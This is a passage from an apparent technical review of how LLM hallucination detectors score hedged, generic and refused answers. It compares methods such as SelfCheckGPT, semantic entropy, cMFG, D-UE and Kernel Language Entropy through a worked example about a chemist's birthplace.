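where the sum runs over the assertions. Suppose a reader takes "possibly" to mean 0.5. After the hedges are removed, "possibly Lyon" in set D has a confidence of 0.5 and a faithfulness of 1. The flat "Lyon" in set B has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.5. If the judge kept the hedges, "possibly Lyon" would also score 0.5, as though the model had hedged for no reason.

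The answer "Somewhere in Europe" gets a perfect 1 because the model states it firmly and never contradicts it. This score correctly measures faithfulness, but it doesn't show that the answer is useful.

A plain average of these scores would favour models that are usually confident and always sound sure, so Yona and colleagues compare models using conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten equal ranges of confidence, average the faithfulness within each range, and average the ten results. If a model always sounds certain, its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over the whole range. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a variant that covers only the range of confidence a model shows.

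A cMFG above 0.5 doesn't prove that a model's hedges are informative. If a model put "possibly" in front of every answer, its decisiveness would always be 0.5. If its confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two would be 0.25, giving a cMFG of 0.75. Yona and colleagues say that random decisiveness gives a cMFG of 0.5, which is true if decisiveness is 0 or 1 with equal chance, but if it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cMFG is 0.67. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) warn that a model that hedges uniformly "provides no signal".

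### The 2024 results

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all now several generations old. They used 932 questions from PopQA, which covers people and works that are often obscure, and 932 from real Google searches.

| Instruction | cMFG across models and datasets | Share of non-answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer briefly | 0.52–0.57 | 1% |
| Give a coarser answer if unsure of the details | 0.51–0.54 | 3% |
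| Hedge if uncertain | 0.51–0.70 | 10% |
| Hedge if uncertain, with four worked examples | 0.52–0.63 | 8% |

With the plain instruction, no model hedged. The highest score, 0.70, came from Gemini Ultra on PopQA, and it dropped to 0.53 when the prompt included worked examples. Even in the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated.

The scores exclude non-answers, which contain no assertion to rate. The hedging instruction therefore removed about a tenth of the questions from the results. If models mainly declined questions on which their answers varied, the test lost some of the cases where hedging mattered most.

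The instruction to answer more coarsely is the closest these experiments come to testing generic answers. Yona and colleagues expected that the instruction might produce "coarser and more-confident answers", but the cMFG can't show whether it did. The instruction did not make the models hedge, and an unhedged model scores about 0.5 however confident it is, because the cMFG weights every range of confidence equally.

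The formula itself favours coarser answers, as SelfCheckGPT's does. Measured against the samples in set B, confidence is 0.5 for both "Lyon" and "France", and 1 for "Europe".

Yona and colleagues checked their confidence and decisiveness scores against human judgement. For 100 examples, the confidence based on the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.97 with the confidence based on the researchers' own labels. They also added hedges to 100 answers and found that the decisiveness scores generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret such phrases.

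The second result has held up less well. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 300 answers in *MetaFaith*, a study of how well 16 models express uncertainty. Scores from the original method correlated with human ratings at only 0.21, compared with 0.67 for their revised prompt and judge. The evidence is stronger for the contradiction verdicts, which a detector depends on, than for the ratings of hedge strength.

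Both studies interpret hedges as a human reader would. But a model could use "perhaps" consistently in its own way, and a detector might then infer the model's confidence from the hedge without sampling. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the confidence of the sentences in which a model used it, then checked how well that average predicted the confidence of new sentences. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset but 0.26 on other datasets. The hedges also had similar averages, so they did little to distinguish levels of confidence, and a detector still has to compare samples.

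### Training models to hedge

In Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, Eikema and colleagues use confidence based on contradiction rate to create training data. They sample ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and use a DeBERTa classifier to compare each answer with the other nine. They map each confidence level to one of nine hedges, from "impossible" to "certain". A language model works the hedge into the answer, or a template adds it at the end. They then train the original model on its own hedged answers.

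Here is what the procedure would do with set B:

| Answer | Other answers that don't contradict it | Confidence | Hedge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | Possible |
| Turin | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | Unlikely |
| Ghent | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | Almost impossible |

The result is a version of set D whose hedges match how often each city came up. A detector that compares complete sentences incorrectly scores the answers of a model trained this way. The answers in set C would become "it is certain that the chemist was born somewhere in Europe".

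Eikema and colleagues trained three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On PopQA, the models' cMFG rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 with hedges worked into the text, and to 0.59–0.73 with hedges added at the end. Without this training, asking the models to hedge gave 0.55–0.59. For the largest model, the gains carried over to two other question sets, while accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. A different list of hedges worked equally well.

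Some of these scores are close to the 0.75 that a model would get by hedging every answer with "possibly", but the trained models varied their hedges. For example, the largest model used "impossible" for 34% of its PopQA answers and "very likely" for 7.5%. If its hedges were shuffled among its answers, the cMFG would be about 0.63, taking each hedge at the middle of its confidence range. The actual score was 0.78, so the hedges carried information about the model's confidence.

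The training doesn't correct the model's beliefs, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is trained to express certainty in that answer. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When the samples are refusals

Both judge prompts contain a rule that a canned response, one that avoids the question, never contradicts anything. This is logically sound, since "that information is not available" gives no birthplace for the chemist. But the formula still counts the refusal among the k samples, so every refusal raises the confidence of the answer under test.

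If the main answer is "Lyon" and all the samples are refusals, "Lyon" gets a confidence of 1. Farquhar and colleagues' rule for biographies instead assigns maximum uncertainty when most answers are refusals. When the main answer is itself a refusal, the prompts give it a decisiveness of 1 and no sample contradicts it, so it would count as perfectly faithful if the researchers didn't exclude non-answers. This exclusion applies only to main answers, so refusals remain among the samples.

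Leaving refusals out of k would be a simple fix. With two samples for "Lyon", two for "Turin" and six refusals, the confidence in "Lyon" would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If every sample were a refusal, k would be zero and the detector would need a separate rule. Neither paper reports how many of its samples were refusals, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Asking for support instead

Liu and colleagues changed the question for the judge, which they describe as deciding whether each sample supports the assertion, as in the prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT. They subtract the resulting score from 1 to get the confidence. The table compares the two approaches for the main answer "Lyon", assuming that the judge outputs "no" whenever a sample doesn't establish the city.

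| Ten samples | Absence of contradiction | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" ten times | 1 | 1 |
| "Lyon" five times, "Turin" five times | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Lyon" twice, "Turin" twice, six refusals | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ten refusals | 1 | 0 |
| "Somewhere in Europe" ten times | 1 | 0 |

If samples must support an answer, refusals and generic samples no longer count as evidence for a specific one. This requirement also brings back the problem that Yona and colleagues wanted to avoid, because the sample "Hawaii" doesn't support the answer "Honolulu". A generic main answer still passes, as it does with SelfCheckGPT.

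The prompt that Liu and colleagues print is looser than their description. The judge has to decide whether the assertion is "consistent with the context above", and "Lyon" is consistent with "somewhere in Europe" but not supported by it. A judge that applied this wording literally would bring the scores back towards measuring the absence of contradiction. The prompt also has no instruction to ignore hedges in the sample, although a separate step removes them from the assertion.

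The 20 comparison answers came from beam search, which looks for the most probable texts instead of drawing answers at random. The share of answers that name a given city therefore may not reflect how often the model would name that city.

Across ten datasets, the 16 models had average cMFG scores of 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to express uncertainty. Choosing the best of several simple instructions for each dataset raised the range to 0.50–0.62. The method the paper is named after adds a system prompt describing a model that is aware of its own confidence, along with examples of hedges. On PopQA, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to as much as 0.74. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple hedging instruction in 83% of comparisons. Since constant hedging can also reach 0.75, the cMFG alone doesn't show how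 closely the new hedges follow the models' confidence.

### Consistency under uncertain wording

A hedge can also be part of the test. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) ask a model a question, then ask it again with the answer already begun as "I am not sure but it could be". If the model completes the sentence with a different answer, they treat the original as suspect. This takes one extra answer instead of ten or twenty.

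An NLI classifier compares the two answers, each preceded by the question. The score is the contradiction logit minus the entailment logit. SelfCheckGPT's NLI formula depends on the same difference, so neither method uses the neutral label.

The researchers tested it on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from 2022. On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, the model kept to its answer 88% of the time when it had been right and 45% when it had been wrong. Beginning the answer with "It must be" produced a similar gap, 83% against 33%. The method therefore doesn't seem to depend on doubt in particular, and other changes to the wording might work too. These are the AUROC values on larger sets of questions:

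| Method | HotpotQA | Google searches |
|---|---|---|
| Second answer begins "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| Second answer begins "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.665 | 0.638 |

In the examples, the classifier succeeded on some answers that follow a hedge and failed on others. It scored "1839" against "I am not sure but it could be 1845" as a strong contradiction. But it scored "Rachel, NV" against "I am not sure but it could be Las Vegas, Nevada" as strong agreement, and these are different places. The paper doesn't make clear whether the classifier received the hedge or only the words the model added after it, so the second score may be unrelated to hedging.

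Generic answers also have an advantage in this test. The classifier rated "7th century AD" and "around the 7th century" as strongly agreeing, and did the same for a description of Opry Mills as a large shopping mall in Nashville and the shorter "a shopping mall". A model that answers "somewhere in Europe" could easily repeat that answer after "I am not sure but it could be", and the detector would not flag it.

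## Agreement and hedging in the answers of current models

Most of the detector tests described so far used models that are now several generations old. Two studies from 2026 used newer ones. One measured how often repeated answers to the same question agree, and the other measured how often hedged answers are wrong.

### Ten answers each to 270 security questions

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, collected 270 questions in which people had asked a chatbot for advice on digital security or privacy. They asked five models each question ten times. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 could search the web and reason before answering. The other two, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 4 Scout, were open models.

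Many of the answers were long, so the researchers compared only the sentences that addressed the question. For each question, two language models drafted a checklist of yes/no criteria for a good answer, and two researchers merged the drafts. The scoring then had four steps:

1. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each check an answer against the list and quote the sentences that meet a criterion.
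2. The program merges the three sets of quotes and removes exact duplicates.
3. For each of the 45 pairs of answers, a DeBERTa classifier scores the entailment between the two lists of quotes in both directions.
4. The average of the 45 scores is the question's consistency score. Above 0.5, the question counts as consistently answered.

The judges' instructions limit each quote to the first ten words of a sentence. In one answer printed in the paper, the first ten words of a sentence are "HTTPS only means one specific thing: the connection between your", which leaves out the statement that the connection is encrypted. Unless the program restored the full sentences, which the paper doesn't mention, the classifier would often have received an opening hedge without the specific claim after it.

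The paper also doesn't give the formula for the entailment score or explain how it treats neutral pairs. It cites two earlier methods that treat them differently. Kuhn and colleagues require entailment in both directions, so a neutral pair counts as a difference. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a method for long answers, leaves neutral out, so the probabilities of entailment and contradiction add up to 1, and its score for a pair is one minus the result of SelfCheckGPT's NLI formula. Zhang and colleagues say they measure entailment rather than contradiction because answers that don't contradict each other can still be irrelevant. But without neutral the choice makes no difference, and an irrelevant sentence can still get a high score.

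The table shows how the chemist example scores under these two rules and a third, which uses the probability of entailment computed over all three labels. The ranges cover the two invented neutral pairs from the discussion of SelfCheckGPT.

| Ten answers | Neutral dropped | Entailment probability from all three labels | Entailment required in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A or set C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
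| "Lyon" seven times, "Turin" three times | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Set B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Set D, every hedge meaning "possibly" | 0.50–0.81 | 0.31–0.32 | 0.31 |
| "Lyon" five times, "somewhere in Europe" five times | 0.80–0.93 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Generic answers pass under every rule. A question also passes under every rule when seven of its ten answers name one city and three name another, because 24 of the 45 pairs still agree. If the researchers dropped the neutral class, set D could fall just short of the threshold or exceed it by a wide margin, depending on two small logits.

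The security study's team chose entailment after inspecting 50 pairs of answers by hand and finding that it matched their judgement better than two measures of text similarity. Some of them had already compared automatic measures with human ratings in *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for which 2,976 people rated how similar pairs of answers were. Existing measures, including semantic entropy, generally didn't match the ratings well. That paper did not test an averaged entailment score, so it doesn't show how well the security study's rule works.

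### Did the models agree on specific advice or general advice?

The same three judges rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 10, using the checklist as a guide. Kim and colleagues averaged the three ratings because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave their own answers the highest marks. A score of 7 or more means the answer is good.

| Model | Questions answered consistently | Average quality | Questions with average quality of at least 7 |
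|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 263 (97.4%) | 6.71 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 (97.0%) | 8.67 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 255 (94.4%) | 8.52 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 249 (92.2%) | 8.47 | 91% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 242 (89.6%) | 7.90 | 77% |

Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models but gave the worst answers. The other four rank in the same order on consistency and answer quality. Generic advice could explain Llama 4's results, since general points are easy to repeat and may meet few detailed criteria. Some checklists do include criteria for detail. For a question about QUIC, a network protocol, one criterion is that the answer names specific software libraries and known vulnerabilities.

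But the checklists also reward clear layout and refusing harmful requests, so an answer can score low without being vague. Factual errors were the most common problem in the lowest-scoring answers, and the examples from Llama 4 are specific. It wrongly stated that Google Workspace can automatically delete inactive accounts, and it mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline.

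The scoring method may also have helped Llama 4. The judges quote only sentences that meet a criterion, so many false statements never enter the comparison. If a model meets only the most basic criteria, its quotes cover only basic points, where its answers are more likely to agree. The models' settings also differed. The commercial ones could search the web, and different search results could make their answers vary.

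GPT-5.5 passed only one question fewer than Llama 4 and gave the highest-quality answers, so high agreement did not require poor advice. The data can't show whether agreement went with specific or general advice, because nobody scored the answers for specificity. To find out, researchers would need to score every answer for specificity and compare those scores with agreement across questions, separately for each model.

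Kim and colleagues do discuss specificity when they describe inconsistent answers, which they classify as contradictions or "differences in specificity". Their example of a contradiction concerns HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. One answer says that it guarantees both encryption and a validated domain name, and another says that it guarantees only encryption. They print three examples of differences in specificity:

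| Question | How the two answers differ | Does one entail the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended file permissions in Linux | Both give the same defaults, but one adds stricter settings for private files | The longer answer entails the shorter one |
| How the login protocol NTLM works and why it is vulnerable | Both mention weak hashing, but only one mentions relay attacks and only the other mentions "pass-the-hash" attacks | No |
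| Top tools for finding security flaws for a reward | One lists 15 tools and the other 17, with 11 in common | No |

The answers in each of these pairs differ in which facts they include. Neither answer is a coarser version of the other, as "Europe" is of "Lyon". The Linux pair is neutral in one direction and the other two pairs are neutral in both, so all three scores depend on how a detector treats neutral. The paper doesn't report how many of the inconsistent questions involved contradictions and how many involved differences in specificity.

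### How often hedged answers are wrong

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied whether hedges in a model's answers indicate errors. They asked five open models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super) 142 factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Each question had a complete version and one without its subject, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Each model answered each version once at temperature 0, which gave 1,420 replies.

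Two of the researchers marked the replies as right or wrong and coded their wording. Phrases such as "I think" and "might" counted as hedges. Without refusals, requests for clarification and four empty replies, 1,169 answers remained. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

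Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedged answers were wrong more often, but most wrong answers had no hedge. As a yes/no signal of error, hedging has an AUROC of 0.57, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two rates. Sadi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.56 with a three-level scale that adds a category for assertive wording such as "definitely".

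The same calculation gives 0.57 on complete questions alone and 0.55 on incomplete ones, so the incomplete questions don't explain the weak result. In each group, about 64% of hedged answers were wrong. When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise they guessed. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

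The definition of a hedge was narrow and excluded answers with "likely", so "it was likely Lyon" would count as unhedged. This could have made the signal look weaker or stronger, depending on how often such answers were wrong.

Both raters initially marked many clarification requests as wrong, including one that began "I'm not sure which team". Before the analysis, the researchers reclassified 247 clarification requests and refusals as abstentions. Counting these replies as hedged errors would have made hedging look like a better sign of error than it was.

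Hedges were even less informative in a test on medical imaging. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) collected 5,460 free-text answers about MRI physics and scanner operation from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Words such as "maybe" and "possibly" were not reliably associated with errors, though the models got between 39% and 63% of the questions wrong. Radau concludes that hedging can't be used to identify unreliable answers. That may be true of these questions, but the results of Sadi and colleagues suggest that it isn't true everywhere.

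Hedges in a model's reasoning seem more useful for judging correctness than hedges in its final answer. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) scored the reasoning that models write before they answer, using a ratio of hedging to checking. Of 5,455 responses from seven models, 1,384 had no hedges in their reasoning, and 96.1% of those were correct. The full method had an average AUROC of 0.79. A detector that compares only final answers can't use the hedges in the reasoning.

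### What a detector loses by removing hedges

A detector that removes hedges before comparing answers loses a sign of error, though a weak one in the tests by Sadi and colleagues. Flagging every hedged answer in those tests would have caught about a quarter of the errors and falsely flagged about a ninth of the right answers.

Exposing the disagreement in set D is probably more useful than the signal this step loses. A detector could also keep that signal by reporting a second score for how decisive the original answers were.

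The second score would add little if models mostly hedge when their sampled answers also vary, because a detector that compares the answers would already catch those errors. Sadi and colleagues planned to ask the questions repeatedly, which could have shown whether hedging and variation occur together, but they did not carry out that part of the study.

### A direct test of the blind spots

Neither study can show whether detectors miss more errors when answers are hedged or generic. Kim and colleagues measured agreement but did not code hedges or specificity. Sadi and colleagues coded hedges but had only one answer to each version of a question, so they could not measure agreement.

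Even if the two kinds of data were combined, a lower AUROC on hedged answers could result from the questions rather than the hedges, because models may hedge more on hard questions and detectors may also perform differently on them. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change how the answers are worded while keeping the questions and the underlying answers the same.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with key information missing. They tested 16 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models. They scored each method by how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when the method discards those it rates most uncertain, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect.

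Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the questions with a single right answer. It scored 0.44 when the researchers added questions with missing information, for which only a request for clarification counted as correct. The models often settled on one interpretation and repeated it, so their answers agreed even though the question had no clear answer. Sadi and colleagues found that models rarely hedge such guesses more than other errors, so agreement and hedging can both fail to indicate an error on the same questions.

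Researchers could test how detectors score hedged and generic answers directly by editing the answers themselves. They could sample ten plain answers to each of several hundred factual questions, then make two edited copies of each set. In one copy, they would add hedges of known strength, changing "Turin" to "possibly Turin". In the other, they would replace each answer with a more general one, such as "Italy" or "somewhere in Europe". They would then run every detector on all three versions.

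Each answer in the hedged copy would keep its label of right or wrong, so any change in AUROC would come from the hedges. Researchers could then compare each detector's result with the one its formula predicts.

The copy with coarser answers needs two sets of labels, one for whether the answer is true and one for whether it gives the town the user asked for, because "somewhere in Europe" can be true even when "Turin" is wrong. A detector might do well on the first set and badly on the second.

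Edited answers may not resemble the ones models normally write, so the test should also include unedited hedged and generic answers. The unedited answers would show how often the problem occurs in practice, while the edited ones would show whether the wording causes it. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

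## Other ways of comparing answers: directed entailment, graded similarity and trained equivalence

Most of the detectors described so far give each pair of answers a verdict, such as "same meaning" or "contradiction". Several research groups have changed how answers are compared. Some keep the direction of entailment, some replace the verdict with a similarity score, and one trained a model to recognise when two answers state the same fact.

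### D-UE: keeping the direction of entailment

A detector that averages the two directions of entailment loses track of which answer was the more specific. Da, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation*, keep both directions. Their method, D-UE, works in four steps:

1. Each sampled answer becomes a point in a graph, with an arrow to every other answer and to itself.
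2. The weight of an arrow is the classifier's probability that the first answer entails the second, plus the share of words the two have in common.
3. The program divides the weights of the arrows leaving each answer by their total, so that they sum to 1. The results form a matrix P.
4. The score is the sum of the positive eigenvalues of P, which shows how far the graph breaks up into separate groups.

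With perfect labels and no word overlap, the score for fully separate groups equals the number of groups, which is 1 for sets A and C and 3 for set B. Set D also scores 3 if its hedges are equally strong, because neutral pairs have almost no entailment probability.

The direction of entailment affects the score when specific and generic answers occur together. Under the same assumptions, nine answers of "Lyon" and one of "somewhere in Europe" score 1.9, while one "Lyon" and nine "somewhere in Europe" score 1.1. Oddly, the score rates the mostly specific set as more uncertain, even though the graph shows which answer is coarser.

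Word overlap shrinks this gap, but it also understates real disagreements. "The chemist was born in Lyon" and "The chemist was born in Turin" share five of their seven distinct words. If all ten answers in set B were sentences of this form, the score would fall from 3 to 1.69.

Da and colleagues also rewrite answers they call vague. In their example, a model read a passage and answered the question "How many students became heroes?" (the correct answer is three). One sample was "These three" and another listed three names. The classifier found little entailment between such fragments and the other answers. Llama 3 then extracted the claims in each answer and completed them using the question. "These three" became "Three students became heroes", and the list of names became a sentence saying that those students became heroes. The entailment probabilities rose after this rewriting.

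This repairs incomplete answers but doesn't make coarse ones more specific. The rewriting model is given only the question and the claim, so it could turn "Europe" into "The chemist was born in Europe" but has no basis for adding a town. The prompts don't mention hedges, so the model might keep or drop "possibly".

Da and colleagues averaged D-UE with each of 11 existing scores on three datasets. The AUROC rose in 30 of the 33 cases, and weak scores accounted for most of the improvement. On GPT-3.5's answers to CoQA, the AUROC of counting clusters rose from 0.51 to 0.67, while that of the best existing score rose from 0.677 to 0.681. On the other two datasets, the best existing score alone did better than every combination.

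### Kernel Language Entropy: grading the similarity

Strict clustering separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues use this example in *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) to argue for degrees of similarity. Their method compares two answers in each direction, gives 1 point for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and adds the two scores. Two paraphrases get 2 points, "Lyon" and "somewhere in Europe" get 1.5, "possibly Lyon" and "possibly Turin" get 1, and "Lyon" and "Turin" get 0.

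These points are the weights of the links in a graph. To turn the graph into a measure of similarity, the method imagines heat spreading along the links from each answer for a time t. Answers with strong links, direct or through other answers, end up sharing more heat. In symbols, the similarity matrix is

K = exp(−tL)

where L, the graph Laplacian, has each answer's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the individual link weights elsewhere. After rescaling K so that its eigenvalues λ sum to 1, the program calculates the von Neumann entropy:

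−Σ λ ln λ

This is the ordinary entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of cluster probabilities. If the answers are nearly interchangeable, one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the entropy is near 0. If ten answers have nothing in common, all ten eigenvalues are 0.1 and the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any clustering, some choice of K gives exactly its semantic entropy.

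The table applies the methods to the chemist example. It assumes perfect labels, takes every hedge in set D to mean "possibly", and leaves word overlap out of D-UE. For Kernel Language Entropy, t is 0.3, the value Hoche and colleagues use when they test that method.

| Ten answers | Discrete semantic entropy, strict clustering | D-UE | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A or set C | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
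| "Lyon" five times, "somewhere in Europe" five times | 0.69 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| "Lyon" five times, "Turin" five times | 0.69 | 2 | 1.37 |
| Set B | 1.03 | 3 | 1.70 |
| Set D | 1.03 | 3 | 0.81 |

Graded similarity solves the problem of the BSkyB dates, where strict clustering flagged answers that differed only in precision. Kernel Language Entropy scores the mixture of "Lyon" and "Turin" more than four times as high as the mixture of "Lyon" and "somewhere in Europe".

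Giving neutral pairs half a point lowers the score in set D to less than half that of set B. Strict clustering and D-UE avoid this drop because they treat a neutral pair much like a contradiction. Removing the hedges first would also prevent it.

Nikitin and colleagues tested their method on 12 models and five question sets. The version described here had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations of model and question set. For the largest Llama 2 chat model, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions. They attribute the improvement to answers that are similar without being equivalent, but don't report separate results for hedged or coarse answers.

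The advantage didn't appear in every later test. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that the same version did worse than discrete semantic entropy on answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Pairwise scores and sentence embeddings

Nguyen and colleagues were concerned with longer answers. On the same kinds of questions, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 4.1 words on average, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B, and longer answers tend to form more clusters. Once every answer has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 for ten samples however similar the answers are. They therefore skip the clustering and calculate

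−(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

where f is the similarity of two answers and τ sets how strongly the closest answers dominate the inner sum. An answer with several close neighbours lowers the score, and an unusual one has limited influence. On one question set, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC by 0.07 compared with semantic entropy.

The similarity f can come from an entailment classifier, from overlapping word sequences or from sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

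Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, average the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers and subtract the average from 1. In one of their examples, a "generality mismatch", one answer says mitochondria produce energy "for the cells" and the other says they provide it "to cells in the body". The pair failed the bidirectional entailment test but had a cosine similarity of 0.974.

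This tolerance also lets more wrong answers through. On real Google searches, with the best threshold for each method, the embedding score accepted 74–78% of correct answers and 22–33% of wrong ones. Semantic entropy accepted 56–67% of correct answers and 17–23% of wrong ones.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, keep the entropy formula but form the clusters from embeddings. They embed each answer with the question in front of it, group the embeddings around representative answers, and choose the number of clusters that makes the clusters compact and well separated. With four older 7-billion-parameter models and five question sets, their method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 settings. They tuned the thresholds for each setting on answers with known correctness. Their prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", which leaves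 little room for hedges.

### A model trained to recognise the same fact

Hoche and colleagues argue that the way these detectors compare answers limits them, rather than the formula applied afterwards. They tested the usual comparison tools on specially built pairs of answers, with up to 1,000 pairs per test.

| Pair | Comparison | Average similarity | What it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortest and longest correct answers to a question | NLI classifier | 0.29 | High |
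| A full correct sentence and the bare name it contains | NLI classifier | 0.27 | High |
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | General sentence encoder | 0.91 | Low |
| A right and a wrong answer that end in the same four words | The answering model's internal state | 0.87 | Low |

For the NLI classifier, the figures average the entailment probabilities in both directions. A long answer that adds a detail entails the short one, but the short one does not entail it, so even a perfect classifier would average only 0.5 on such a pair. Classifier error accounts for the rest of the shortfall from 1. The sentence encoder tends instead to score different answers too high, because it responds more to shared topic and wording than to the fact that answers the question.

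Their replacement is a sentence encoder that they trained further. They sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 3,160 real search questions, and a larger model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. They then drew sets of two right answers and one wrong one from each of the 1,720 questions that had enough of both. Training moved the encodings of the two right answers closer together and the encoding of the wrong one further away. Because all three answer the same question, the encoder can't succeed by recognising the topic and has to find the words that state the fact.

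The trained encoder gave an average similarity of 0.80 between the short and long correct answers, and 0.57 between the sentences and bare names. Hoche and colleagues substituted it into seven existing detectors and tested them on 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of which involved questions about images. AUROC improved in 120 of the 126 settings. The best detector with the new encoder averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best original detector. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73.

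Every detector that compares answers improved on every text dataset. The only declines on text questions came from the one detector of the seven that uses token probabilities from a single answer. The new comparison was also about 30 times faster, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of processing each pair.

### Hedged and generic answers in the encoder's data

The paper doesn't mention hedged answers, generic answers or refusals in either the training or the test data. Some may well be there, because the test prompts don't limit the length or form of an answer.

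If the reference answer is Lyon, a grader would probably mark "possibly Lyon" right and "possibly Turin" wrong. Training on these grades would teach the encoder to group "possibly Lyon" with "Lyon" and separate it from "possibly Turin", as set D requires. In a check on 232 correct answers, the word or word fragment with the most weight in the encoder's comparison fell within the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a random choice. Words such as "possibly" may therefore have little influence.

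No training pair consists of two wrong answers, though. If the correct answer is Lyon, the encoder is not directly trained to separate "Turin" from "Ghent", or to treat two refusals as equivalent. Hoche and colleagues expect the training to generalise to wrong answers. They give one supporting example, in which two sentences that name Madrid as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.98.

For generic answers, the result depends on whether the grader marks them correct, because the method assumes that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning. If the grader accepts "somewhere in Europe", training pulls it towards "Lyon", and the encoder learns to ignore a difference that an NLI classifier can detect. If the grader rejects it, training pushes the two apart.

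### Why better comparison can't separate set A from set C

All these methods can be written as U = F(S), where S is the matrix of pairwise comparisons and F is the formula that turns it into a score. Suppose one model answers "Lyon" ten times and another answers "somewhere in Europe" ten times, both in identical wording each time. If equivalent answers get the maximum value, every pair within each set gets that value. The two matrices are then identical, so F must give both sets the same score.

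The argument holds however accurate the comparison is. Sets A and C differ in what each answer says about the chemist, but within each set every answer entails every other and every pair has the highest degree of similarity. Checking the direction of entailment or grading similarity therefore doesn't separate the two sets. Better comparison can correct the scores of sets B and D, where the answers differ from each other.

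In practice, set C may score slightly higher than set A because it contains ten different wordings. Hoche and colleagues' encoder gave two sentences that both name Paris a similarity of 0.975 rather than 1. Raveendran and colleagues' method would amplify such differences because, as they describe it, the program sorts the answers into at least two clusters unless their embeddings are practically identical. Ten wordings of "somewhere in Europe" would therefore get a positive entropy, while ten exact repetitions of "Lyon" would get 0. Ten wordings of "Lyon" would also get a positive entropy, however, so the method would not reliably separate vague answers from specific ones.

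*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* makes a parallel argument about stable wrong answers, which most current methods also can't detect.

### Could token probabilities supply the missing information?

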